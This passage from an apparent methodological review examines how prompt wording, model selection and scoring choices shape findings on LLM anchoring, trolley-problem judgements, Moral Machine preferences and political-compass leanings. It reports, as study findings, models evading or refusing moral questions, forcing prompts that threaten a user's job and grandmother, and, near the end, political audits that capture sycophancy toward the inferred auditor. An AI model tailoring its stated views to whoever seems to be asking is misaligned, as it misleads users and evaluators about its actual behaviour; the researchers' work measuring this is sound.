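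The resulting curve starts below zero, crosses the human range and ends above 1.0. Vaccaro does not report which choice moved the index most, although a specification curve can provide this information. Crainic, Yee and Koh show this in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* by dividing up the variance in simulated survey answers.

Other experiments suggest that delivery matters, but not in the same way for every model. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. In one method the model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor. In the other, the prompt mentioned an unrelated number, such as where a slot machine had stopped. GPT-4o showed anchoring on 36.7% of questions with the comparison and 12.8% with the unrelated number. For three of the smaller models the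 unrelated number had the stronger effect. (The methods used different questions and measures, so delivery may not explain the whole gap.)

The answer format, which Vaccaro did not vary, can matter even more. Jhang told models that a number came from a random generator, then asked for either a single estimate or five weighted estimates. With a single estimate, the open model Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95 and gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model from OpenAI, had 0.04. With five estimates, Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.34 and gpt-oss-120b's rose to 0.20, which narrowed the gap between the two models from 0.91 to 0.14.

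### Three papers from one curve

A researcher could choose models, system messages and questions with indices between 0.3 and 0.6 on Vaccaro's curve and report human-like anchoring. Another could choose specifications near zero and conclude that language models, unlike people, ignore irrelevant numbers. A third could report the negative values and propose that models overcorrect when they notice an anchor.

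Published conclusions differ in roughly this way. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, told models playing sellers to use anchoring in price negotiations, and concluded that it influences models as it does people. A pricing experiment, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, found anchoring in GPT-4o and a weaker effect in GPT-4.5. The other models gave identical answers whatever the anchor, so the study would have found no anchoring without those two.

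Reverse anchoring is harder to find in the literature, perhaps partly because of the scoring rules. Huang and colleagues got negative indices on a few questions and took absolute values to keep them from cancelling out the positive ones. They counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the index was above 0.4, so an index of −0.5 becomes 0.5 and can count as evidence of anchoring. They also removed the highest and lowest 15% of answers, far more than many researchers would. Their main result, that models showed anchoring on 22% to 61% of questions, depends on all these decisions.

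### Three models from different families

Selecting which models to report can create what Vaccaro calls an "illusion of robustness". In Vaccaro's hypothetical example, a researcher reports consistent, human-like anchoring in three models from different families and with different architectures. Agreement across the three suggests that the effect isn't a quirk of one company's training, but the researcher may have tested more models and reported only these. With ten models, there are 120 possible sets of three, and the reader sees only one.

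The size of the problem depends on what the researcher counts as agreement. Suppose that none of the ten models is anchored, and that the researcher wants at least three to show a significant effect in the expected direction. Each model has a 2.5% chance of doing so through sampling luck alone, and the chance that at least three do is only about 0.2%.

Real but local effects produce one much more easily. Suppose that, under any given prompt, each model has a one-in-four chance of having a true index in the human range, regardless of what the other models do. Three models chosen in advance will all land there with probability (1/4)³, or 1.6%. If the researcher can choose the trio afterwards, it is enough for any three of the tested models to land there:

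| Models tested | Possible trios | Chance that at least one trio is all "human-like" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 20 | 17% |
| 10 | 120 | 47% |
| 20 | 1,140 | 91% |

Requiring the three models to come from different families gives only limited protection against selective choice. If each model has a 25% chance of being suitable, and the researcher has three models from each of three families, the chance of finding at least one suitable model is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, for each family, and 0.58³, or 19%, for all three. That is still twelve times the 1.6% for a trio chosen in advance. If the researcher can also try each of Vaccaro's nine combinations of system message and delivery, the chance rises to 86% if the combinations give independent results, though in practice they would be correlated, which lowers it. The same calculation applies to a researcher looking for three models with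 no anchoring, if a quarter of models show almost none.

As with a hand-picked wording, rerunning the experiment on the three models would not show that they had been selected. Readers need the results for the models that were left out.

The choice of models can change a paper's conclusion even when most models agree. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight models as judges that score answers. Adding information that included an earlier score shifted the ratings of seven of them, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but had no clear effect on Llama-3.1-8B. A paper that tested only three of the eight could use any of 56 trios. In 35 of these, all three models are anchored, so the paper could suggest that the effect is universal. The other 21 include Llama-3.1-8B and would suggest that the effect depends on the model. Reporting "seven of eight" avoids the problem,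 and Vaccaro's preregistration template would require it by having researchers list every model beforehand.

### Do the 2,430 versions test the same claim?

Vaccaro describes each specification as defensible, but they are not all equivalent. A multiverse that tests a particular claim about anchoring would have to be much smaller.

The human-like persona is the easiest option to exclude. It suits a study of whether models can simulate human participants, but for a claim about the model's own estimates, it has the same flaw as the reckless gambler in the risk experiment. The incentive is less of a problem because a promised reward for accuracy does not change the question.

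Delivery is harder to classify. A number mentioned in passing is plainly irrelevant, but a model could reasonably take the number in a comparison question as a hint, since people seldom ask whether a river is longer than some absurd figure. Jhang therefore presents the same number either as random output or as coming from a reliable source. Only a shift towards the random number is clearly a bias. Researchers also use "anchoring" for effects that involve no number. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for the influence of whichever document comes first on a page of search results, an effect that should not be included in the same multiverse as the Mississippi question.

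Anchor distance looks more like a moderator, a variable worth studying because it changes the size of the effect. If distant anchors have a weaker effect than near ones, that is a finding about anchoring, and pooling the distances hides it. Jacowitz and Kahneman's percentile rule sets the distance, so the researcher doesn't have to choose it. But the rule fails when a model gives the same estimate every time, as most models in the pricing experiment did, because the 15th and 85th percentiles are then equal. Jhang instead multiplies and divides the true answer by 1.5, which for a river of 2,340 miles gives anchors of 3,510 and 1,560.

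The distance between the anchors also affects how noisy the index is. Suppose that chance separates the two medians by 100 miles. That changes the index by about 0.05 when the anchors are 1,930 miles apart, but by 0.5 when they are 200 miles apart. Some of the values below zero or above 1 on Vaccaro's curve could be noise of this kind. Checking would require the number of replies per specification, which is not in the paper, although Vaccaro has made the data and code public.

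The five questions belong in a robustness multiverse because a general claim about anchoring should not depend on whether the question concerns rivers or mountains. Researchers should treat them as a small sample of possible questions and report both the average and the spread across them. They should also check whether the models already know the answers. In Jhang's experiment, this check flagged GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Jhang ran no confirmatory anchoring tests on those models. As models learn more facts, ordinary trivia questions will become steadily less useful for detecting anchoring.

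Only 20 of the 2,430 specifications apply to a claim about one model, one anchor distance and one delivery method. They combine two system messages, five questions and two outlier rules, and averaging over the questions leaves four. Which models to include depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to say that GPT-4o is anchored needs a separate curve for GPT-4o. A claim about language models in general requires a representative sample of models, and three families are a small sample for that purpose.

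### A wide range can hide a consistent direction

Vaccaro makes no claim about whether anchoring in language models is real, and the range of the curve could not settle the question. With 2,430 estimates, a few will be extreme even if most are similar. If the indices followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest would be around −0.3 and the highest around 1.1. Like the range of the curve, that range starts below zero and ends above 1.0, yet about 98% of the specifications would show anchoring in the usual direction. Doubling the standard deviation would lower that share to 84%.

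Vaccaro does say that most of the possible analyses would lead to a different conclusion from consistent human-like anchoring, but "different" could mean weaker anchoring, stronger anchoring or none. The median and the share of positive estimates would have been more informative than the two ends of the curve. Both would still depend on Vaccaro's mix of models and prompts, in which a third of the specifications use the human-like persona.

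The size of the effect is clearly not consistent across the 2,430 specifications. It remains open whether the direction is, but several other studies found mostly positive effects. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reports this for six open models, including the now very old Llama-2-7B. In *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026), numbers in the prompt accounted for between 18% and 77% of the variance in the scores that six vision models gave to images. The study also tested three of the models with four ways of presenting the number. The size of the effect varied, and a bare score such as "8/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B.

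These results may not carry over to newer models. In Jhang's experiment, published in November 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both had small average anchoring indices when the anchor was a random number and they gave a single estimate. The effect on Sonnet was not statistically significant, and GPT-6.1 Sol's index may be low only because it could already answer the questions correctly.

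## Moral dilemmas: are reasoning models more utilitarian?

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Utilitarians judge actions by their consequences, so they would usually sacrifice the one person in either case. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even if they do more good than harm, so they typically reject pushing the man, though many accept pulling the lever.

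*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) used the two dilemmas to test whether a model's ethics change as its reasoning improves. The idea came from psychology, where Joshua Greene has linked utilitarian judgements to deliberation and deontological ones to emotion.

### A thousand answers to one question

Pfeffer and colleagues compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini, which works through a problem before it replies. The trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", followed by an instruction to answer only with yes or no and to give the number of people who would die. The footbridge prompt had the same form, with the question "Should I push the person off the bridge?" They ran each prompt 1,000 times on each model, with default settings.

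| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

o1-mini gave the utilitarian answer, "yes", far more often in both dilemmas, which Pfeffer and colleagues saw as "clear evidence for a systematic shift in ethical stances". They wondered whether models that are better at logic rely more on utilitarian calculation because personal rights are harder to operationalize.

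The size of the footbridge gap depends on how non-answers are treated. It is 40 percentage points if they count as "not yes", 60 if refusals are dropped, and 67 if evasive replies are dropped too. The paper's figure leaves out the refusals, on the grounds that they probably came from restrictions on violent content, and the text reports a change of close to 60 points. For the trolley, the same three rules give gaps of 58, 57 and 43 points. A gap remains in both dilemmas under all three rules, so any weakness in the finding must come from something other than the treatment of non-answers.

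Pfeffer and colleagues acknowledged that they had not varied the prompts to test for consistency. Two of them had reason to expect inconsistent answers, because they had co-written *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). For that paper, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked the first version of ChatGPT, in December 2022, several differently worded versions of essentially the same question about sacrificing one person to save five. ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

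### Four models, four wordings

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment on March 5, 2026 with the same prompts and 1,000 requests per model and dilemma. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so an exact repeat was possible only for GPT-4o (the August 2024 version). Himmelreich added two 2025 reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024 that does not reason before replying.

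The pattern reappeared with the original prompts. GPT-4o answered yes to the trolley dilemma 30% of the time, o3 87% and o3-mini 100%. GPT-4o answered yes to the footbridge dilemma once in 1,000 requests, o3-mini 3% of the time and o3 10%.

On March 14, Himmelreich tried four wordings, including the original, with 100 requests each. The "reversed" prompt asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No". The "described" prompt described the whole scenario instead of naming the problem, but still asked "Should I pull the lever?" The "neutral" prompt named the problem and asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" The table gives the percentage of yes answers, with the percentage of non-answers, if any, in brackets.

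| Dilemma and model | Original | Reversed | Described | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 (69) | 14 (72) | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 (14) | 94 (6) | 94 (6) | 97 (2) |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 (86) | 2 (52) | 71 | 53 |
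| Footbridge, o3 | 5 (55) | 6 (28) | 43 (30) | 9 (3) |

Neither the direction nor the size of the trolley finding holds across all four prompts. GPT-4o trails the reasoning models by 72 to 86 points under the original and reversed prompts, but the gap disappears under the other two, where GPT-4o is slightly ahead of o3.

Testing a second non-reasoning model would have cast doubt on the result, even without rewording the prompt. GPT-4o-mini was already available when Pfeffer and colleagues ran their study, and in Himmelreich's replication it answered yes to their exact trolley prompt 99.2% of the time, the same figure they reported for o1-mini. If they had used GPT-4o-mini as the comparison, they would probably have found no gap between the models on the trolley problem, though they would still have found one on the footbridge problem (40% against about 8%). As with the hand-picked trios of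 anchored models, readers could not see what the missing model would have done.

GPT-4o-mini's apparent utilitarianism, however, may partly reflect a tendency to say yes. Himmelreich also asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?", with the possible answers spelled out as "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever". GPT-4o-mini chose the yes option 91% of the time, which contradicts its other trolley answers. This tendency can't fully explain its answers, because the model rejected pushing the man in 93 to 100% of replies under three of the four footbridge wordings.

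### Refusals mistaken for values

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low yes rate on the original trolley prompt mainly to safety refusals. In the run of 1,000, 49% of its replies were non-answers. Some were short refusals ("I'm sorry, I can't answer that."), but most apologised and then discussed the dilemma at length without choosing. The 30% yes rate, taken alone, could therefore be misread as moral opposition to sacrificing people. Under the described and neutral prompts, the non-answers disappeared and almost every reply was a yes.

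This explanation seems right but is incomplete. In the 2025 data, only 28% of GPT-4o's trolley replies were non-answers, and 31% were a plain no. If every non-answer had been a yes, the yes rate would have been 69%, still 30 points below o1-mini's. Refusals also can't explain the noes, which disappeared under the described and neutral prompts.

Himmelreich's supplement contains a further complication. When the prompt was "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o left only 3% of the questions unanswered, but it said no 59% of the time and yes 38%. Removing the refusals is therefore not enough to make GPT-4o look utilitarian. (The supplement has seven trolley wordings, and the paper's main table shows the four above.)

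The phrase "Should I" doesn't trigger the refusals by itself either, since the prompt that describes the problem also uses it, and GPT-4o answered yes to that prompt all 100 times. The trouble seems to come from asking for advice about a problem that the prompt only names. A few dozen replies contained no refusal language, and some of these asked which version of the problem the user meant.

In the footbridge dilemma, o3 refused 55% of the original requests but only 3% of the neutral ones. Its yes rate rose only from 5% to 9%, while its no rate rose from 40% to 88%. o3-mini refused 86% of the original requests, but with the neutral wording it answered yes 53% of the time and no 47%. A model that refuses under one wording may give either answer under another, so a researcher who guesses the missing answers is likely to get some models badly wrong.

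The refusal rate also depends on how refusals are defined. Of the 1,000 replies GPT-4o gave on March 5, 13.7% were refusals if only curt ones count, and 43.6% were if replies that apologise and then discuss the dilemma also count. The yes and no rates are the same under both definitions, so the choice was harmless in this case.

A response format with no room for a non-answer can overstate how often models endorse an action. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) put 14 dilemmas to 16 models as proposals that "They should" or "They should not" do something, and recorded whether the model agreed. Four small open models endorsed the action 24% of the time under "should". Under "should not", they disagreed with the prohibition 77% of the time, which the usual scoring also treats as endorsement. When people coded a sample of the full replies by hand, they found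 that the agree/disagree scoring had overcounted genuine endorsement by 38%. Elkins and Chun also tried a language model as a coder, but it too turned abstentions into verdicts.

### The same prompt, nine days later

GPT-4o's yes rate on the original trolley prompt was 30% on March 5 and 14% on March 14, although the prompt, settings and model version were identical. The difference is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Within the first session, the rate stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the run. Pfeffer and colleagues had found 41.5% with the same version.

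Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or in some other part of the system that delivers the replies, and calls the result unnerving. The counts fit that suspicion fairly well, since non-answers rose from 49% to 69% while the share of yes among clear answers changed less. That share was 57% in the original study, 59% on March 5 and 45% on March 14, though the last figure rests on only 31 replies.

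A version number therefore doesn't fully specify the system being tested. OpenAI's replies include a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration that produced them, but Himmelreich did not record it and so could not check whether the configuration had changed. A simpler precaution is to run all the wordings in one session, in mixed order. If Himmelreich had compared the neutral wording on March 14 with the original wording on March 5, some of the difference would have been due to the date. Rerunning the original alongside the new wordings avoided this problem.

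### Is "Should I?" the same question as "Is it permissible?"

Himmelreich treats all the wordings as attempts to measure the same disposition to endorse the utilitarian option. If the disposition exists, the answers should converge across wordings. The label "neutral" means only that the question doesn't depend on who is acting, and Himmelreich does not claim that any wording shows what the model "really" thinks better than the others do.

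The wordings do look equivalent for the two views the study set out to compare. A utilitarian thinks the act that saves the most lives is both permissible and required, so they answer yes to both questions. Someone who thinks the sacrifice is wrong answers no to both.

But many people think that pulling the lever is permitted without being required, so they can consistently answer yes to "Is it permissible?" and no to "Should I?" Since many deontologists hold this view, a yes to the neutral trolley question is weak evidence of utilitarianism. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern in the footbridge case, calling pushing permissible 92% of the time but almost never saying that the user should push. That could be a quirk of the prompt or a coherent if unusual moral position.

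Two results count against the charitable reading. Elkins and Chun found an explicit judgement that something was merely permissible in just one of 198 hand-coded replies, so models seldom draw the distinction unprompted. The reasoning models also endorsed pushing more often when asked what the user should do than when asked what is permissible. o3 said the user should push in 43% of its replies to the described prompt, but called pushing permissible in only 9% of its replies to the neutral one. This is inconsistent, because whatever someone should do is also permissible. The comparison is confounded, though, because the described prompt told the story and the neutral one only named it. Himmelreich did not test a full description with a question about permissibility, which would have separated the two changes.

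The answer also depends on the claim. Pfeffer and colleagues were worried about people asking ChatGPT for moral advice, and they chose a short, direct question because such users would probably ask one. If the claim is about advice, "Should I?" is the right wording, and refusals should be reported as a main result. But they also wrote about ethical stances and a "utilitarian turn", and a stance should appear under both questions.

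None of this matters much for the trolley, because the described prompt keeps "Should I?" and removes the contrast on its own. The choice of wordings does decide the verdict for the footbridge.

### What is left of the footbridge result

Pairing each of the two reasoning models with each of the two non-reasoning models gives four comparisons per wording. Across the three wordings other than the neutral prompt, the reasoning model gives more yes answers in 10 of 12 comparisons. The two exceptions are differences of 2 and 5 points, well within the noise for 100 requests. The pattern is reasonably consistent across these wordings, although several of the differences that support it are just as small. Including the neutral prompt makes the count 12 of 16 and adds two large exceptions, in which GPT-4o-mini's yes rate is 39 points higher than o3-mini's and 83 points higher than o3's.

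Under every wording, OpenAI's reasoning models are more willing than GPT-4o to endorse pushing the man, but their lead varies from 2 to 71 points. The broader claim, that reasoning models in general are more willing to do so than non-reasoning models, holds only if one rejects the neutral wording or finds a principled reason to exclude GPT-4o-mini.

It's also doubtful that reasoning is the cause. o1-mini and GPT-4o differ in size and training as well, and o1-mini may not represent reasoning models well. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), which used dilemmas about self-driving cars, o1-mini had an extremely strong preference for saving the larger group, while the full o1 model behaved much like GPT-4o. A researcher who chose o1 as the reasoning model might have found no shift toward utilitarian answers.

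A better test is to switch reasoning on and off within one model. Madur (2026) did this in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* with five newer models and 100 moral scenarios, 15 of them trolley problems. The yes-or-no verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Madur also asked the models to name the ethical framework behind each verdict. With reasoning on, DeepSeek moved towards utilitarianism, GPT-5.5 named both utilitarianism and deontology more often, and the other three hardly moved. These shifts in framework were all 5 points or less, and each model gave only three replies per scenario in each mode.

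This is fairly good evidence against the idea that reasoning generally makes models more utilitarian, but Madur used light reasoning settings. Average reasoning per reply ranged from 33 tokens (word fragments) for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen. Claude's average is about two sentences, too little to test the effect of long deliberation properly. The two models that reasoned the most also had the most changed verdicts, although five models are too few to draw a firm conclusion from this.

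### The Moral Machine under other labels

The Moral Machine was a large online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave similar scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the small open model Llama-2-7B, all from 2023. GPT-4 received 10,000 scenarios and the others 50,000. Each scenario described two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the model had to choose one. Takemoto measured a preference by how much an attribute, such as being young instead of old, changed the probability that the model spared a group.

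Most of the models preferred to save humans over pets and more people over fewer, as people do, and their preferences were often stronger than people's. But PaLM 2 leaned slightly towards saving fewer people, and Llama 2 was close to neutral between humans and pets.

Oh and Demberg (2025) reproduced the Llama 2 results almost exactly in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. When they changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all of the model's preferences reversed.

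The cause was partly that Takemoto's program had not balanced the two options. The larger group, the pets, the elderly, the high-status, the physically fit and the men each fell under Case 1 about three times in four. A model that always answered "Case 1" regardless of the scenario would therefore appear to have preferences on all six dimensions. When the choice was between passengers and pedestrians, each side always appeared under the same case. Under the original labels, Llama 2 chose Case 1 in only 53% of its valid replies, so the imbalance is unlikely to account for all of its apparent values. Under the new labels, however, nearly all of its valid replies were "(B)", and the imbalance made it appear to have moral preferences.

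Oh and Demberg rebuilt the scenarios with balanced options and tested four open models from 2023 and 2024 under 16 prompt forms, which were eight versions of the prompt, each with both kinds of label. One version was the original. Each of the others swapped the labels, swapped the contents, separated the instructions from the scenario with two bars or with three hash signs, turned the final instruction into a question, asked which case was better "for you" instead of for autonomous driving, or forbade replies beginning with "I", which rules out "I cannot choose".

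They also selected about 1,000 scenarios per dimension in which the two groups differed only on that dimension. For each alteration, they compared three answers to the same scenario: one to the original prompt, one to the altered prompt with Case labels, and one to the altered prompt with letter labels. The table shows how often the three answers were not all the same, averaged over the seven alterations.

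| Dimension | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More or fewer lives | 73% | 45% | 30% | 22% |
| Humans or animals | 88% | 56% | 36% | 16% |
| Young or old | 90% | 54% | 56% | 59% |
| High or low status | 51% | 59% | 47% | 45% |
| Fit or unfit | 82% | 59% | 55% | 59% |
| Women or men | 80% | 67% | 66% | 70% |

Oh and Demberg treat rates near 50% as a sign that a model can't tell the options apart. That seems a little strict, because three random answers would fail to match 75% of the time. Even by the 75% standard, Llama 2's answers are no better than guessing on most dimensions.

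The preferences for saving more lives and for saving humans over animals held up best. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B kept the direction of both with some consistency. The preference for saving the young, which is strong in people, did not hold up, and even Llama-3.1-70B gave mismatched answers in 59% of the scenarios about age. For Llama 2, no preference kept a reliable direction. Flip rates don't measure how large the surviving preferences were under each prompt, and the sizes can't be taken from Takemoto's original study because many of its values had already changed with the balanced data.

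Some of the prompt changes are debatable. Asking which case is better "for you" is arguably a different question. Swapping the labels puts Case 2 before Case 1, a format that may be rare in the models' training data. This swap was by far the most disruptive change for Llama-3.1-70B. Without it, that model's mismatch rate falls to about 14% for the number of lives and 10% for humans or animals, so those two preferences look more robust, but the rate for age stays at 56%.

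A control experiment by Oh and Demberg helps explain the failures. The models chose between killing pedestrians and sparing them, with no tradeoff. Averaged over the prompt versions, Llama-3.1-70B chose correctly 99% of the time with Case labels and 94% with letters. It could therefore follow the task, and its inconsistent choices about age probably reflected the lack of a settled preference. Llama-2-7B scored 90% with Case labels but only 51% with letters, which is chance, so its apparent values under letter labels mostly reflected a failure to handle the format.

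Both studies also excluded Llama-2-13B because it replied to almost every scenario that it could not choose between the two cases. Oh and Demberg consider this the best response available to a model that can't reason reliably about dilemmas, but they still followed Takemoto's rule for excluding invalid replies. The rule is sensible for estimating preferences, but it means that a survey of how models handle moral dilemmas omits the one model that consistently declined to choose.

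Oh and Demberg tested the prompt alterations only on open models, so their results are weak evidence about GPT-4 and weaker evidence about current systems. Their conclusion that the models lack moral reasoning also relies on a standard that people may not meet. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that human moral judgements also shift with the order of the scenarios and the wording of the question, and Oh and Demberg had no human group answering the 16 versions. More recent work suggests that models are now sensitive to different features of the prompt. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the verdicts of four models were comparatively robust to surface noise but highly sensitive to the point of view from which a conflict was told. Himmelreich's change from "Should I?" to "Should you?" is a small example of such a change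 in point of view.

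## Political leaning: do language models lean left?

Much of the evidence that language models lean left comes from questionnaires written for people. The most popular is the Political Compass Test (PCT), an online quiz dating from 2001. It presents 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and offers four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on two scales from −10 to +10, an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. To test a model, researchers give it the propositions one at a time, usually tell it to pick one of the four answers, and score the replies as they would a person's.

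Models usually land in the libertarian-left quarter. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 26 models in which 96.3% of placements fell there. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the PCT because other questionnaires show a lean in the same direction. That is a fair point, but many of those questionnaires also force a choice between fixed answers, so they could share a flaw with the PCT.

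### When models may decline to choose

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test (PCT) to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice. In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave the test without the forcing instruction to ten models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Three of the four GPT versions never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral, picked one for only about three-quarters of the propositions. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95 and argued both sides in 63, but only 6 were refusals.

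They then added forcing instructions of increasing strength, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave almost no valid answers, while GPT-3.5 gave them for at least 81% of propositions. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but not those that mentioned bad consequences. The forcing instruction therefore partly determines which models can be assigned a political position.

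Röttger and colleagues also reworded the opening question in ten ways for the two most compliant models. Mistral scored 3.6 points left of centre and 5.2 points on the libertarian side when asked for its "perspective" on each proposition, but 6.0 and 3.5 points when asked how it "perceives" each one. GPT-3.5 moved about as far between two of the wordings. Both shifts were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same compass in 2020, but both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings.

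Finally, they asked the two models to write freely, for instance in a blog post, while taking a clear stance. On 23 propositions, Mistral mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text, and GPT-3.5 did the same on 19. Neither model moved from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. This suggests that the format changed how readily the models agreed with propositions, whatever their politics.

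On the PCT, a general tendency to agree or disagree looks like ideology. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, judge that agreement is the right-wing or authoritarian answer to 36 of the propositions and the left-wing or libertarian answer to only 20. On the social scale, agreement is the authoritarian answer to 25 propositions and the libertarian answer to 10, so a model that disagrees more will look more libertarian. When models answered freely, most of the changes on that scale were towards the libertarian side (85% for GPT-3.5 and 69% for Mistral), while about two-thirds of the changes on the economic scale were towards the right. Free answers therefore weakened the usual finding that models lean left economically, but strengthened the finding that they lean libertarian socially.

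### Which choices move the score

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models (Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3) with the same ten wordings. They also varied three generation settings: the temperature, the number of candidate words at each step, and the number of draft replies explored in parallel. Only the number of parallel drafts had a significant effect, and only for Falcon.

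Phrasing and fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) mattered more. Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on eight datasets, half of them political, and collected 2,693 PCT results. They report F-statistics, which compare the variation between conditions with the variation within them and don't translate into compass points. With about 670 results per model, however, they convert roughly into shares of variance, setting aside the variance due to the other factor:

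| Choice | Social scale | Economic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing | 5% to 29% | 6% to 23% |
| Fine-tuning | 2% to 5% | 0% to 25% |

Neutral training data shifted the scores about as often as political data did. Kamal and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt the test, since people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae. They go too far in saying that people give the same answers however a question is framed. Röttger and colleagues cite survey research showing that people are sensitive to wording too, though much less than these models are.

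A better questionnaire removes some of the problem. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) object that nobody has documented how the PCT was developed, and that some of its items are loaded or irrelevant (one is about astrology). They combined the PCT with political items from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, for 89 statements in total. They used each statement in its original form, reworded, and reversed to express the opposite view. They then paired each version with ten prefixes, such as "Please respond to the provided statement", which made 30 prompts per statement. Running every prompt three times on each of 11 models gave 88,110 replies.

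For each side of politics, they subtract the share of replies that disagree with that side's statements from the share that agree. Calling the results B(left) and B(right), the lean is

(B(right) − B(left)) / 2.

The lean runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 30%, and agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 70%. Then B(left) is 0.4, B(right) is −0.4 and the lean is −0.4. A model that agrees with everything scores (1 − 1)/2, or zero, so unlike on the PCT, habitual agreement does not produce a lean.

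Even the most left-leaning models were in the middle of the left-hand quadrant, at roughly −0.5 on each dimension, and GPT-4 was near zero. No prefix moved an instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow requests) to the right-hand side. The base models, which lack that training, averaged close to zero and could change sides depending on the prefix. Llama-2-7B was moderately left with one prefix asking for its opinion and strongly right with "Please respond". The PCT also made GPT-3.5 look more left-wing than the World Values Survey items did. These estimates leave out about a third of the replies because an automatic classifier could not label them with enough confidence.

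Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) come closest to a multiverse analysis of the PCT in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, sampling 300 combinations of language, framing, instruction, answer labels and answer order at each of three levels of numerical precision. Most models leaned libertarian-left on average. Changing the prompt's language often moved the coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

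They also counted how many economic answers pointed left; guessing would give 50%. The share rose from 50% in the smallest Gemma model to 71% in the largest, and from 55% to 67% across the Qwen models. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre of the compass only because its answers were indistinguishable from guessing, so a score near zero can mean either moderate answers or inconsistent ones. Answer order can also distort the score. If the order isn't balanced, a model that always picks the first option scores more than four points from the centre on the social scale.

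Most instruction-tuned models, except the smallest and perhaps GPT-4, still lean the same way after these changes of wording, language and questionnaire. The size of the lean does change, and changing one word can shift it by three points. None of these tests varied who appeared to be asking.

### Telling the model who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel varied that in April 2026. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 with three instruments: the PCT, 25 items from the Political Typology quiz by the American pollster Pew Research Center, and a pool of 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys. For the survey questions, they knew how Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning respondents had answered, and they measured which group's answers each reply was closer to.

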